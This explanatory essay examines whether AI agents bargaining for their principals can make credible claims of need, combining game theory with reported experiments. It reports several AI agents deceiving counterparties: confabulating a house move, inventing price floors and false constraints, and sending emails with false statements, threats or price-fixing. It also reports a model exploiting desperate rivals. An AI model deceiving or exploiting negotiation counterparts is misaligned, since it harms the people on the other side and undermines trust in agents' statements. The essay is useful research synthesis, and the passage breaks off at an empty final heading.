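# Honest claims of need between negotiating AI agents

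## What a claim of need is and why it may be false

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and some now buy, sell, bargain and divide up resources with other agents. Economists call the person or firm behind an agent its principal, and *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI. In a claim of need, one agent (the claimant) tells another (the listener) that the claimant's principal would be badly off without something, such as a cheaper bicycle or a share of a scarce supply. The claim may be false because the listener usually cannot see the principal's circumstances, and the claimant may do better for its principal by inventing a hardship or exaggerating a real one.

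Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market of this kind, which the company ran for a week in December 2025 among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what manner, and the answers shaped the standing instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the office chat system, and no human stepped in once trading began. They struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and afterwards the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

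One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, who would be much happier if he got the item he was negotiating for. Rowan wanted it "really dramatic". The agent advertised for a bike of any kind, which "would just turn everything around for this poor, tired cowboy". Another agent offered, for about $75, a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair. Rowan's agent used a stage direction to describe itself wiping away a tear, mentioned the holes in its boots and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested $65, and they agreed on that price.

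It is impossible to say whether the plea earned Rowan those ten dollars. Sellers also lower their opening prices when no one pleads, and $65 is the midpoint between $75 and $55. Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market, and in some of them a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented part of the staff. In one copy, Haiku represented the same seller and sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Rowan's request for a cowboy had not changed, so it cannot explain the $27 difference.

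Some participants had asked for hard bargaining instead, and Anthropic checked whether it helped. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for that. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell either. These results don't show whether pleading works, because Anthropic sorted the interviews by whether people asked for aggression and did not compare agents that claimed hardship with agents that did not. The cowboy was also an obvious joke among colleagues, so a listener had little reason to take it literally.

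A less dramatic episode is more worrying. In a long exchange about a day out with an employee's dog, one agent excused its slow reply by saying that life had got busy with "moving into my new place". Anthropic treats the detail as a confabulation and suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human who chats online. The excuse was harmless and had nothing to do with need, but an agent that can invent a house move unprompted can also invent rent arrears. A listener would have no way to tell such an invention from a story the principal had ordered, or from the truth. Experiments are needed to show how often language models lie when they stand to gain, and it is also unclear how much an agent knows about its principal after a ten-minute interview. The incentive to lie is clear, because persuading an agent can be profitable. In an earlier trial, Anthropic's own staff goaded an AI shopkeeper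 into selling at a substantial loss.

### Need, money and haste

In the sense that matters to a listener, a principal's need for something is how much worse off the principal would be without it. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) similarly holds that a person needs something when the quality of their life depends on whether they have it. Colton counts only things that bring the person's life closer to a satisfactory level, so someone can need rent money but not money for a vacation home. The definition used here drops that threshold because a listener with several claimants has to compare large needs with small ones.

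The threshold matters again when the listener asks whether it ought to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a Ferrari that needs new leather seats. That claim may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to supply the seats. A listener can therefore fully believe a claim of need and still decline to help.

Because need is judged against life "without it," it also depends on the alternatives. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt, who needs a large campfire, warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. If this person gets the clothes, the need for a fire shrinks. So a claimant can mislead a listener even when everything it says about the hardship is true, for example by describing the long walk to work without mentioning the bus.

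Need is easy to confuse with willingness to pay, which also depends on how much money a person has. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity...*, separates the two with a simple formula for how much of a scarce good someone buys:

amount bought = A − B × λ × p + ε

Here p is the price, A and B are constants, ε is the person's need relative to the average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person, which is higher for the poor than for the rich. Suppose A = 10, B = 1 and p = 5, and ten units are available for two people. The first is poor and needy (λ = 1.5, ε = 2) and buys 4.5 units. The second is rich and needs the good less (λ = 0.5, ε = −2) but buys 5.5, so the person with less need gets more. If their incomes were equal, they would buy 7 and 3 units, which Weitzman takes as the ideal division.

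Equal rations of 5 and 5 come closer in this case, though they ignore need. In Weitzman's model, the price does better than equal rations where needs differ widely and incomes do not, and worse where incomes are very unequal. Whoever hands out the good generally can't achieve the ideal division, because they lack the information to tell one kind of person from another. A claim of need could supply that information if the listener could believe it.

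The philosopher David Wiggins, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, distinguishes the gravity of the harm that follows from an unmet need from the urgency of preventing it. A failing roof in a dry season is grave but can wait, while a phone about to die before a call is urgent but fairly trivial. Urgency matters in bargaining because the side in a hurry tends to give way. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software has little reason to hurry, since its running costs are low and falling, and that an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. That patience helps a principal who planned ahead much more than one who must move out on Friday.

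### Sharing and haggling

What a claimant gains from a false claim depends on the listener's goal. In a sharing problem, the listener controls a supply and wants to distribute it according to need, like a food bank or a laboratory that divides time on its machines. The principal gets more if it looks needier, so the claimant has an incentive to exaggerate.

Haggling is more complicated because the listener wants a good price for its own principal. It would most like to learn the other side's reservation price, the worst price at which that side would still deal rather than walk away. Suppose a bike would be worth $90 to a buyer who has only $55. A seller who believes the buyer has only $55 gains nothing by asking for more, and will accept $55 if the bike is worth less than that to the seller. A seller who hears only that the buyer badly needs a bike will hold out for more. A buyer may therefore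 get a lower price by looking poor but a higher one by looking desperate. Rowan's agent sent both messages when it pleaded that it "ain't got much", but it had undermined its claim of poverty with a listing that announced it had up to $100 to spend.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, tested the effect of feigned hardship. In 1,737 rounds, language models haggled over an item that cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and for which the buyer would pay at most 60. Each model received one of seven personas, including a "desperate" one told to exaggerate neediness, beg and plead. Desperate buyers paid 46.74 on average, against 50.99 for buyers with no assigned personality. Desperate sellers did no better than sellers with no assigned personality, getting 47.50 against 47.54. This may be partly because the instruction printed for one desperate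 seller was to plead in order to spend less, which is a buyer's aim.

The same printed round includes a false claim of need. In its private reasoning at the start, the buyer dismissed the seller's distress as a negotiating tactic. Near the end, the seller said it could not go below 50 without defaulting on its loans, but its instructions mentioned no loans and its cost was 40. The buyer inferred from the seller's emotional state that 50 was truly the seller's limit and accepted, though 50 was also comfortably below the most the buyer would pay.

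The desperate buyers in these results were acting, since every buyer had the same limit of 60 and none needed the item more than any other. Competitive buyers, who pushed instead of pleading, paid about as little (46.38). The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may plead better or be less easily fooled by pleading.

Sellers may charge more when they can see that a buyer is desperate. In a simulated contest between AI models that each ran a vending machine, Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup, Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (2026). According to Inc., Andon Labs, which built the simulation, listed "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation" among the model's concerning actions. This is a single episode, and the need was apparently real, at least within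 the game. Human buyers have long known that revealing too much can raise the price. Shahidi and colleagues recall that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners could not raise their prices on learning who wanted it.

A negotiating agent has reason to exaggerate its principal's poverty and hide their desperation. Even an honest statement can be a mistake. In one test conversation in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), an agent revealed that its client would accept as little as $145, and settled for exactly $145. Sellers may misstate their costs for the same reasons that buyers misstate their limits. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between two different models that includes a false claim about cost.

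### A hundred hours of computing time

Suppose a research institute can give one scientist up to 100 hours of computer time this week. The institute's agent is the listener and the scientist's agent is the claimant. The scientist's need, n, is the number of hours below which the week's work would suffer. This measures need by the gap between what a person has and what would meet the need in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that a woman who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and has 1,500 has a claim for 500.

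The claimant knows n, but the listener knows only that n is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Game theorists call n the claimant's private information and the values n could take the claimant's possible types. The listener wants to give exactly n hours, because too few would leave work undone and too many would leave hours idle that others could use. The claimant wants more than n, because spare hours are of some use to the scientist and cost them nothing.

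Let the listener's loss from granting g hours when the need is n be (g − n)², the same squared measure that Weitzman uses. A miss of 20 hours then counts four times as much as a miss of 10. The listener therefore does best to grant the average of the needs it still considers possible, which is 50 hours if it knows nothing more and 80 if it learns that the need is above 60.

The usual way to analyze what the two agents will do is to look for an equilibrium. An equilibrium consists of a rule for what the claimant says at each level of need and a rule for what the listener grants after each message, such that neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone. The listener's beliefs must also fit the claimant's actual rule. If only claimants with needs above 60 ever say "urgent", the listener must take "urgent" to mean a need above 60. An equilibrium can serve as a benchmark for language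 models' behavior, though it doesn't predict that behavior. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares the deals that agents reach in a supply chain with the equilibrium deals to find where an agent creates value, gives it to the other side or destroys it.

If the listener believes and grants every claim, a claimant that needs 40 hours but would like 60 does best by claiming 60. Honest claims that are always granted therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Such an equilibrium would be a separating one, in which claimants with different needs send different messages, and the listener's loss would be zero.

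At the other extreme, called pooling, every claimant sends the same message, such as "I need all 100 hours". The message carries no information, so the listener grants 50 hours whatever it hears, and no claimant can gain by saying anything different. Pooling is therefore an equilibrium, but a poor one, because a scientist who needs 10 hours gets the same 50 as one who needs 90. The grant misses the true need by 25 hours on average, and the average squared loss is 100²/12, or about 833.

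## What unsupported claims of need convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Most claims of need start out as cheap talk, and in the computing example they are uninformative because the scientist always benefits from spare hours. Suppose the listener grants 70 hours to anyone who says "urgent" and 30 to anyone who says "routine". Every claimant then says "urgent", including one that needs 5 hours, so the listener learns nothing and goes back to granting 50. The same thing happens with any two messages that lead to different grants, because every claimant picks the one that brings more hours. The only remaining outcome is pooling, in which every claimant asks for all 100 hours.

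A claim that takes no effort to make and that nobody can check can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer that must place a recruit, Sally, in one of two jobs. The demanding job suits people of high ability and the undemanding one suits people of low ability, but only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, the employer learns nothing from her claim. Such a claim is informative only if what the speaker wants depends on the truth. For example, someone who asks a charity for shoes in size 42 is believable because shoes in another size would be no use to them.

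### Claimants that want only a little more

Many claimants want more than they need, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what such a claimant can convey. Suppose idle hours count against the scientist's next application, so the scientist wants only 10 hours more than the work needs. If the work needs 40 hours, the scientist would like 50, and would be as unhappy with 90 as with 10. The extra 10 hours are the claimant's bias. The listener wants to grant exactly what the work needs.

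Exact figures are not credible here either. If the listener believed them, every claimant would add 10 hours. If the listener then subtracted 10, every claimant would add 20, and so on. Talk can still be useful because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, this argument assumes that a message must have a precise meaning. If the listener recognises only "low" and "high", "high" may bring a claimant with a modest need far more than it wants, which gives it a reason to say "low".

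For this to be an equilibrium, the line between "low" and "high" has to fall at a particular need, c. A listener that hears "low" knows the need is between 0 and c, and grants the average, c/2. A listener that hears "high" grants (c + 100)/2. A claimant whose need is exactly c must be indifferent between the two, or else claimants just to one side of the line would switch messages. Its ideal grant, c + 10, must therefore lie halfway between the two grants:

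c + 10 = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 100)/2] = c/2 + 25

This gives c = 30, with grants of 15 and 65 hours. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives the same example on a scale from 0 to 1. A claimant that needs 29 hours would like 39. The lower grant is 24 hours below that and the higher one is 26 hours above it, so the claimant truthfully says "low". A claimant that needs 31 hours would like 41, which is closer to the higher grant.

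Two vague words cut the listener's average squared loss from 833 to about 308. The claimants' average loss, measured from what they would like, also falls, from 933 to 408. It would be only 100 if they all reported their exact needs and the listener believed them, so claimants as a group are worse off because they are tempted to exaggerate. The results for individuals are still crude, since a scientist who needs 31 hours and one who needs 100 both get 65.

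If the bias is b hours instead of 10, the line falls at 50 − 2b. It reaches zero at a bias of 25 hours, and from that point on nobody says "low" and talk conveys nothing. Smaller biases allow more messages. There can be up to three at a bias of 5 hours, with lines at about 13 and 47, and up to seven at 1 hour. Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium divides the possible needs into bands like these. In this example, each band is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so the listener learns least about the people with the greatest needs.

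A listener therefore loses little by asking for "low" or "high" instead of a figure, because claimants would exaggerate any figure they gave. But this works only for claimants who would dislike getting far more than they need. Someone asking for money, or for anything they could resell, will usually want as much as possible, so they will claim "100" whatever their actual need.

### Why a ranking can be credible

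Even a claimant with unlimited wants can say something believable if it wants more than one thing. Suppose it asks for water and firewood, and wants as much of each as it can get. Its need for each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the two needs are independent. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that "water matters more to me than firewood" can be credible, even though "I badly need water" conveys nothing, for the reasons above.

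If the listener believes the ranking, its best estimate is 67 for the larger need and 33 for the smaller, and it grants those amounts. Whichever need the claimant ranks first, it can get more water only by giving up firewood, so it does best to put the greater need first. Suppose a grant is worth the need multiplied by the amount, and the needs are 80 for water and 40 for firewood. The true ranking yields 80 × 67 + 40 × 33 = 6,680, and the false one yields 80 × 33 + 40 × 67 = 5,320.

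The argument requires that an extra unit be worth more to the claimant when its need is greater, a property economists call supermodularity. The listener must also want to give more when the need is greater. The two can still disagree by any amount about how much the claimant should get in total.

In this example the ranking cuts the listener's average squared loss per good from 833 to 556. With five goods the loss would be 278, slightly less than the loss of 308 from saying "low" or "high" when the claimant wanted only 10 extra hours. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that as the number of unrelated goods grows, a complete ranking comes to convey nearly everything.

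Needs often rise together, however, and this seriously limits what a ranking can convey. A family that has lost its home needs water, firewood, food and blankets more than other families do, but its ranking of the four won't reveal that. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make the same point about a stock analyst, whose ranking can show how each share compares with the rest but not where the whole market is heading. A destitute family and a comfortable one can both truthfully say that water matters more to them than firewood, so their rankings help a listener decide what to give each family but not which family to help.

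Unsupported claims can credibly convey who needs more when one agent speaks for several people. A professor who would overpraise every student can still credibly tell an employer which of two is better. Similarly, an aid organisation's agent could credibly rank five families by need, provided it gave equal weight to the interests of all five.

If the claimant had a favourite, the listener would have to allow for that. The same is true of a claimant that can resell water for more than firewood, because it will tend to rank water first whatever it needs. When the bias is small and the listener knows about it, a ranking can still convey something weaker. "Water first" might then mean only that the need for water is at least half the need for firewood. A large bias often makes the ranking uninformative. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), a later paper by the same two economists, shows that even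 a speaker whose wishes do not depend on the truth can always make some credible comparison, though it may not be the one the listener would most like to hear.

### Free talk in haggling

A buyer haggling over a single item is in a worse position because it wants a lower price whatever its circumstances. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves that when a seller sets the price of one good for one buyer, cheap talk beforehand cannot make either of them better off.

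Their example shows that buyers may not tell the truth even when honesty would benefit both sides on average. An item is worth $100 to 5% of buyers, $50 to 30% and $10 to the remaining 65%, and the seller's cost is either $40 or zero. Without talk, the seller charges $50 at either cost. Now suppose the $50 buyers identify themselves and pay $50, while all the others say "A". A seller who hears "A" charges $100 if its cost is $40 and $10 if its cost is zero. On average, the seller's profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's surplus from $2.50 to $2.70. But a $50 buyer who says "A" can expect to gain $24, while one who tells the truth gains nothing. So they all say "A", the seller anticipates this, and the price returns to $50. Pleas of poverty have the same problem, because any plea that would lower the price for a poor buyer also attracts buyers who are not poor.

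Talk becomes useful again when there is something besides price to discuss. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. Half the buyers will pay $40 for their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The rest will pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to the less fussy half.

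Suppose instead that buyers name a colour before they learn which car the dealer has. A dealer with a red car charges $40 to a buyer who said "red" and $46 to one who said "blue". The dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected surplus rises from $0.50 to $2. Naming a colour works much like ranking water and firewood. No buyer gains by naming the wrong colour, because the statement lowers the price of one car and raises the price of the other.

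Farrell and Gibbons (1989) argued in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that unsupported claims can affect a negotiation. A negotiator can credibly convey eagerness, for example, because an eager party tends to get a worse price but a better chance of a deal. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found signs of this in millions of online negotiations. Items with asking prices at exact multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than items at less round prices, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. In an earlier version of the study, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, the offers also came 6 to 11 days sooner. The economists argue that impatient sellers use round numbers to show that they will take less, and that patient sellers don't copy them because they would lose money on the price.

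A seller has more reason to believe "I need this by Friday" than "I can't pay more than $55", because a buyer who looks desperate pays more and one who looks poor pays less. Buyers who understand this will be careful about how much they reveal. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2017) models a buyer who gets a better-fitting but more expensive offer by describing its tastes more fully. In this model, buyers do best in the equilibrium with the vaguest descriptions that still allow trade.

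### How language models use free talk

All of this assumes that speakers lie whenever they benefit from it and that listeners know this. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than the theory implies. The theory also leaves open what happens when talk could convey information, because there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles at random and the listener ignores everything. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd for people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of a claim and then ask why the speaker would want it believed. Language models learn from human writing and may behave the same way, but only experiments can show whether they do.

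In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured both lying and trust. Two copies of the same model haggled over a staple such as rice, soap or bread. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each side had its own reservation price, and the researchers varied who knew the other's. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each played 320 negotiations.

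GPT-5.2, given the true limits, then read the conversations and scored them for honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means an outright lie about one's limit, 1 means misleading claims that are not technically lies, and 2 means keeping quiet about inconvenient facts. For credulity, 2 means weighing claims critically and 4 means trusting the other side even at one's own expense. When one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, depending on the model, which means it was typically misleading. The uninformed side averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, which is slightly too trusting.

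The uninformed side got the better price in all five models, though one would expect the informed side to profit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the gain from trade as an uninformed buyer and 68% as an uninformed seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side conceded, while the informed side's false claims were not convincing enough to change the price. The listeners' offers therefore did not reflect trust in those claims, even if their replies may have sounded trusting.

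Agents that exchange claims of need usually cannot see each other's circumstances. Listeners were warier when neither side knew the other's limit, and the four larger models had average credulity scores between 1.44 and 1.89 in that condition. A lie could still succeed. In one of these negotiations, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that it could not go below $2.30. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the gain from the trade.

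Training another small model, Qwen3-8B, for profit made it less honest. Its reward was its share of the gain from trade. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points when the researchers trained it as a buyer, and by 0.44 or 0.72 points as a seller, depending on the training method. The method that caused the 0.72-point fall also produced a seller whose average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money.

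Some of that fall may reflect harder bargaining rather than more false statements. In one example, a trained seller opened by saying that it wanted a fair price for both parties, but asked for more than the buyer's limit. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models tested, gave the seller 0 for honesty, though the opening message contains no plain lie. The claims were about price limits for groceries that either side could trade elsewhere, so neither side had a hardship to report or invent.

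*Used Car Salesbots?* shows how often speakers mislead, but a listener also needs to know how often a particular claim is true. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, allows a rough estimate. In its 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over an order of stock. Only the buyer knew whether to expect high demand, averaging 80 units, or low demand, averaging 40. The seller considered the two equally likely. A buyer with high demand has an incentive to pose as one with low demand so that the seller won't ask for a bigger payment. This lie understates what the buyer could use, so it is more like pleading poverty than exaggerating need.

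Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the buyers' public messages in 2,158 of these negotiations by what they conveyed about demand. The table gives the average share of a buyer's turns in each category.

| Buyer's true demand | Truthful | Deceptive | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48.2% | 4.0% | 47.8% |
| Low | 52.1% | 1.4% | 46.5% |

If every high-demand buyer had posed as a low-demand one, a claim of low demand would have been true only half the time. The figures in the table imply it was true about 93% of the time (52.1 against 4.0), which is probably too high. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku also read the buyers' private reasoning and found that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers truthfully signalled their demand in 64.7% of theirs. Those rates imply that a claim of low demand was true about 82% of the time, still well above half.

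These odds may not last. Buyers from the strongest group of models posed as the other type in 11.1% of their turns, against 4.5% for the weakest group, so the lie may become more common as models improve. The models were also not especially good at choosing when to lie. In theory, a high-demand buyer has more reason to pose when it is impatient, but the most impatient ones did so in 9.2% of turns and the most patient in 17.8%.

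A false constraint, such as a spending cap that does not exist, is the closest thing to invented hardship in these negotiations. Claude Haiku labeled 9.4% of the buyer and seller turns it examined as containing false constraints. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats these labels as exploratory because no human annotators validated them.

Neither experiment gave the agents needs that changed over time. Needs did change in the vending-machine simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 overcharged desperate rivals for chocolate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 runs of that simulation, each covering a simulated year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. By this count, 12.6% of the emails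 contained a false statement of fact, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices.

When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter, the odds that its email made an unsupported claim of need were 1.58 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29), enough to raise a rate of 12% to about 18%. The result depends on which model classifies the emails. The odds ratio fell to 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. It was 1.10 for emails that all three models flagged. Falling revenue, a different kind of hardship, had no detectable effect. The strongest link was with receiving such claims. An agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one when at least one of the last five emails from the same counterparty had contained one.

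This is not evidence that needy agents exaggerate their need. About 85% of the false factual claims concerned past payments or deliveries, and many may have been honest errors. Of the emails with claims that agents could have checked, only 15.5% were sent immediately after the agent checked all of those claims. Claude Sonnet found no explicit intent to deceive in the available reasoning behind 131 emails with false factual claims, but it saw only summaries. Li and colleagues cannot tell whether agents short of stock misstated facts to obtain supplies or were too busy to check them.

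If the link with low stock is real, the agents most likely to say something false would be the ones that were in fact running out. A false statement about a past payment would then be poor evidence that a claimant had invented its need.

### Pleading with an AI seller

Fewer studies have tested hardship pleas themselves. The desperate buyers in Jeon and colleagues' experiment got lower prices, but none of them had a real need. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also had AI buyers bargain emotionally with AI sellers. The buyers were given emotions that changed from turn to turn. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates, was used to find the sequences of emotions that saved the most money in the fewest rounds. The sellers had no emotional instructions. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 played both roles in 20 scenarios involving goods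 such as furniture, electronics and vehicles.

Buyers saved more with the evolved sequences of emotions than with a single fixed emotion or none. But the prompts only specified the buyer's emotion at each turn, such as anger, and the sequences combined several emotions, so the savings do not show what a claim of hardship is worth.

Sadness on its own did badly in a larger experiment. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none and had them haggle over 350 products. Sad buyers reached a deal in 6.35% of negotiations, against 15.33% for buyers with no assigned emotion. When they reached one, they got 10.0% off the retail price instead of 8.6%, a difference well within the variation between models. Deals were rare partly because the experiment set the buyer's budget below the seller's cost in half the negotiations. The five models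 were also old, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Luca and colleagues tested tone by telling sad agents to "show moderate flexibility while maintaining constraints", an instruction that doesn't mention illness, debt or any other hardship a seller might pity. To find out whether an AI seller can recognise hardship, researchers would have to give some buyers a real hardship, with consequences if they fail to get the item, and let other buyers tell the same story falsely. They could then compare the prices each group paid with those paid by equally needy buyers who said nothing, a comparison that none of these three experiments made.

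## Provable needs and the pressure to disclose them

A claimant can sometimes support its claim with hard evidence, which is proof it could produce only if the claim were true. In the computing example, the evidence could be the scientist's job queue, a list of the programs waiting to run and the hours each will take. Suppose the scientist's department signs the list, so that nobody can alter it, and gives it only to the scientist. The claimant can show the list or withhold it, but cannot show a false one. As before, every scientist welcomes spare hours, so a claim without evidence would convey nothing.

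The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that when people can prove their claims, almost everyone does worse by staying silent. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) summarises the argument, which starts with the people who have the most favourable facts to prove, in this case the scientists with the greatest needs.

At first the listener has no reason to think silent claimants differ from the rest, so it grants them the overall average of 50 hours. A scientist who needs 80 hours does better by showing the queue, and so does everyone else who needs more than 50. Once they all do, the silent claimants are those who need between 0 and 50 hours, and the listener cuts their grant to 25. Now anyone who needs between 25 and 50 hours does better by showing the queue, which lowers the silent claimants' average need to 12.5. The next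 round lowers it to 6.25, and after ten rounds a silent claimant gets about three minutes.

The listener can reason through these rounds in advance instead of playing them out. It then takes silence to mean no need at all, and a claimant that expects this shows its queue at once, without being asked. Economists call this chain of inference unraveling. It produces the separating outcome that cheap talk could not, in which every scientist gets exactly the hours the work needs and the listener's average squared loss falls from 833 to zero.

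Showing only part of the evidence doesn't help. A scientist who needs 35 hours could reveal just enough of the queue to prove a need of at least 30 and hope the listener assumes 60. But a scientist who needed 60 would have shown more, so the listener should assume the lowest need the evidence allows and grant 30.

All this depends on conditions that real claims of need often don't meet. Every claimant must have the evidence, and showing it must cost nothing. Nobody must be able to forge it, since a forgeable document proves little more than a bare claim. The listener must know that the evidence exists, know that every claimant wants to look needier, and draw the right conclusion from silence. It must also be able to respond to small differences in need, the condition that Shishkin and colleagues examine.

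### Claimants with nothing to show

Many people in need cannot prove it. A scientist who is still writing the programs has no queue to show, just as a tenant who earns cash has no payslip. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985 for companies that may or may not have news to report. Suppose three quarters of the scientists have a signed queue, those with and without one have the same range of needs, and nobody can prove that they lack one.

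Some claimants now stay silent because they can't prove their need, so others can stay silent to hide a low one. Among 100 scientists, for example, 25 have no queue to show and must stay silent. They need 50 hours on average. If the listener grants 33 hours to anyone who stays silent, the scientists who have a queue but need less than 33 hours will also stay silent. There are 25 of them, and they need about 17 hours on average. The 50 silent scientists therefore need 33 hours on average, so the listener is right to grant that amount, and nobody has a reason to act differently.

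The same calculation works for any share p of claimants who hold evidence. Let t be the need below which they keep quiet, measured as a fraction of the 100-hour scale. The listener's grant to the silent must equal their average need:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

The numerator is the total need of those who stay silent, and the denominator is their number. The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. If p is ¾, then s is ½ and t is ⅓, which gives the 33 hours above.

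| Share of claimants with evidence | Hours granted to the silent |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Half | 41 |
| Three quarters | 33 |
| 99% | 9 |

Scientists who honestly have no evidence are worse off when most others can prove their needs. When nobody can prove anything, a scientist who needs 90 hours gets 50. When 99% of scientists can, one who needs 90 but has no queue to show gets 9. The average squared miss for scientists without evidence roughly triples, from 833 to about 2,500, even though the listener does its best with what it knows. Better systems of proof therefore hurt anyone they leave out, so before a listener draws any conclusion from a missing document, it should find out how often people in the claimant's position would have one.

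People may also lack evidence because they chose not to obtain it. *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from...* (Schudy and Utikal, 2017) compared three privacy rules in a laboratory game where players could collect information about themselves, much as a patient decides whether to take a medical test. In theory, everyone takes the test if the result stays private, and nobody does if they must disclose it. Participants' choices differed in that direction. When the result might leak, they behaved much as they did under full privacy. If a listener insists on seeing every record, fewer people may therefore collect the information in the first place.

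Claimants can also safely stay silent when the listener doesn't know the evidence exists. An institute that has never heard of signed queues keeps granting 50 hours to scientists who show nothing, and only those who need more show their queues. This protection is fragile, because once one claimant shows a queue, the listener will expect one from the next.

### What proof costs

Proof usually takes some time or money, and it may mean giving up some privacy. Robert Verrecchia worked out the consequences in 1983. Suppose getting the queue signed is equivalent to losing 10 hours. If scientists who stay silent receive 50 hours, only those who need more than 60 will get proof. The silent scientists then need 30 hours on average, so everyone who needs more than 40 gets proof, which lowers the average to 20, and so on. The process stops at a need of 20 hours. A scientist with that need ends up with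 10 hours either way, because proof brings 20 hours minus the 10 lost, and silence brings the average of the needs between 0 and 20.

The threshold is always twice the number of hours that proof uses. If proof uses 50 hours or more, nobody provides it, and the listener goes back to granting everyone the average.

However, disclosure costs don't always stop unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies company managers and investors, proves that full disclosure remains possible exactly when nobody's cost exceeds the value of what they can prove. Suppose the cost is always a tenth of the need. A scientist who needs one hour is left with 54 minutes after disclosing, while a suspicious listener would grant nothing in response to silence, so everyone can still disclose. A flat cost of 10 hours violates the condition because a scientist who needs 5 hours would end up worse off by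 disclosing than if the listener assumed no need at all.

Flat costs therefore lead people with small needs not to disclose them, which does little harm. The harm is greater when proof costs most for those who need most. An illness, for example, can both create a need and make it hard to gather documents. If proof costs more than any grant could repay, the person is in the same position as Dye's claimants with no evidence, and the listener will mistake a large need for a small one.

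Claimants as a group may also prefer that nobody could prove their needs. The average grant is 50 hours whether or not anyone discloses, because the listener always matches its grants to the average need. If proof uses up 10 hours, 80 of every 100 scientists choose it, and the group loses an average of 8 hours per scientist. Only those who need more than 60 hours end up with more than the 50 everyone would get without proof. In return, the listener's average squared loss falls from 833 to about 7. Whether this is worth the lost hours depends on how much more an hour matters to the scientists with the greatest needs than to those with the smallest.

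### When silence is ambiguous

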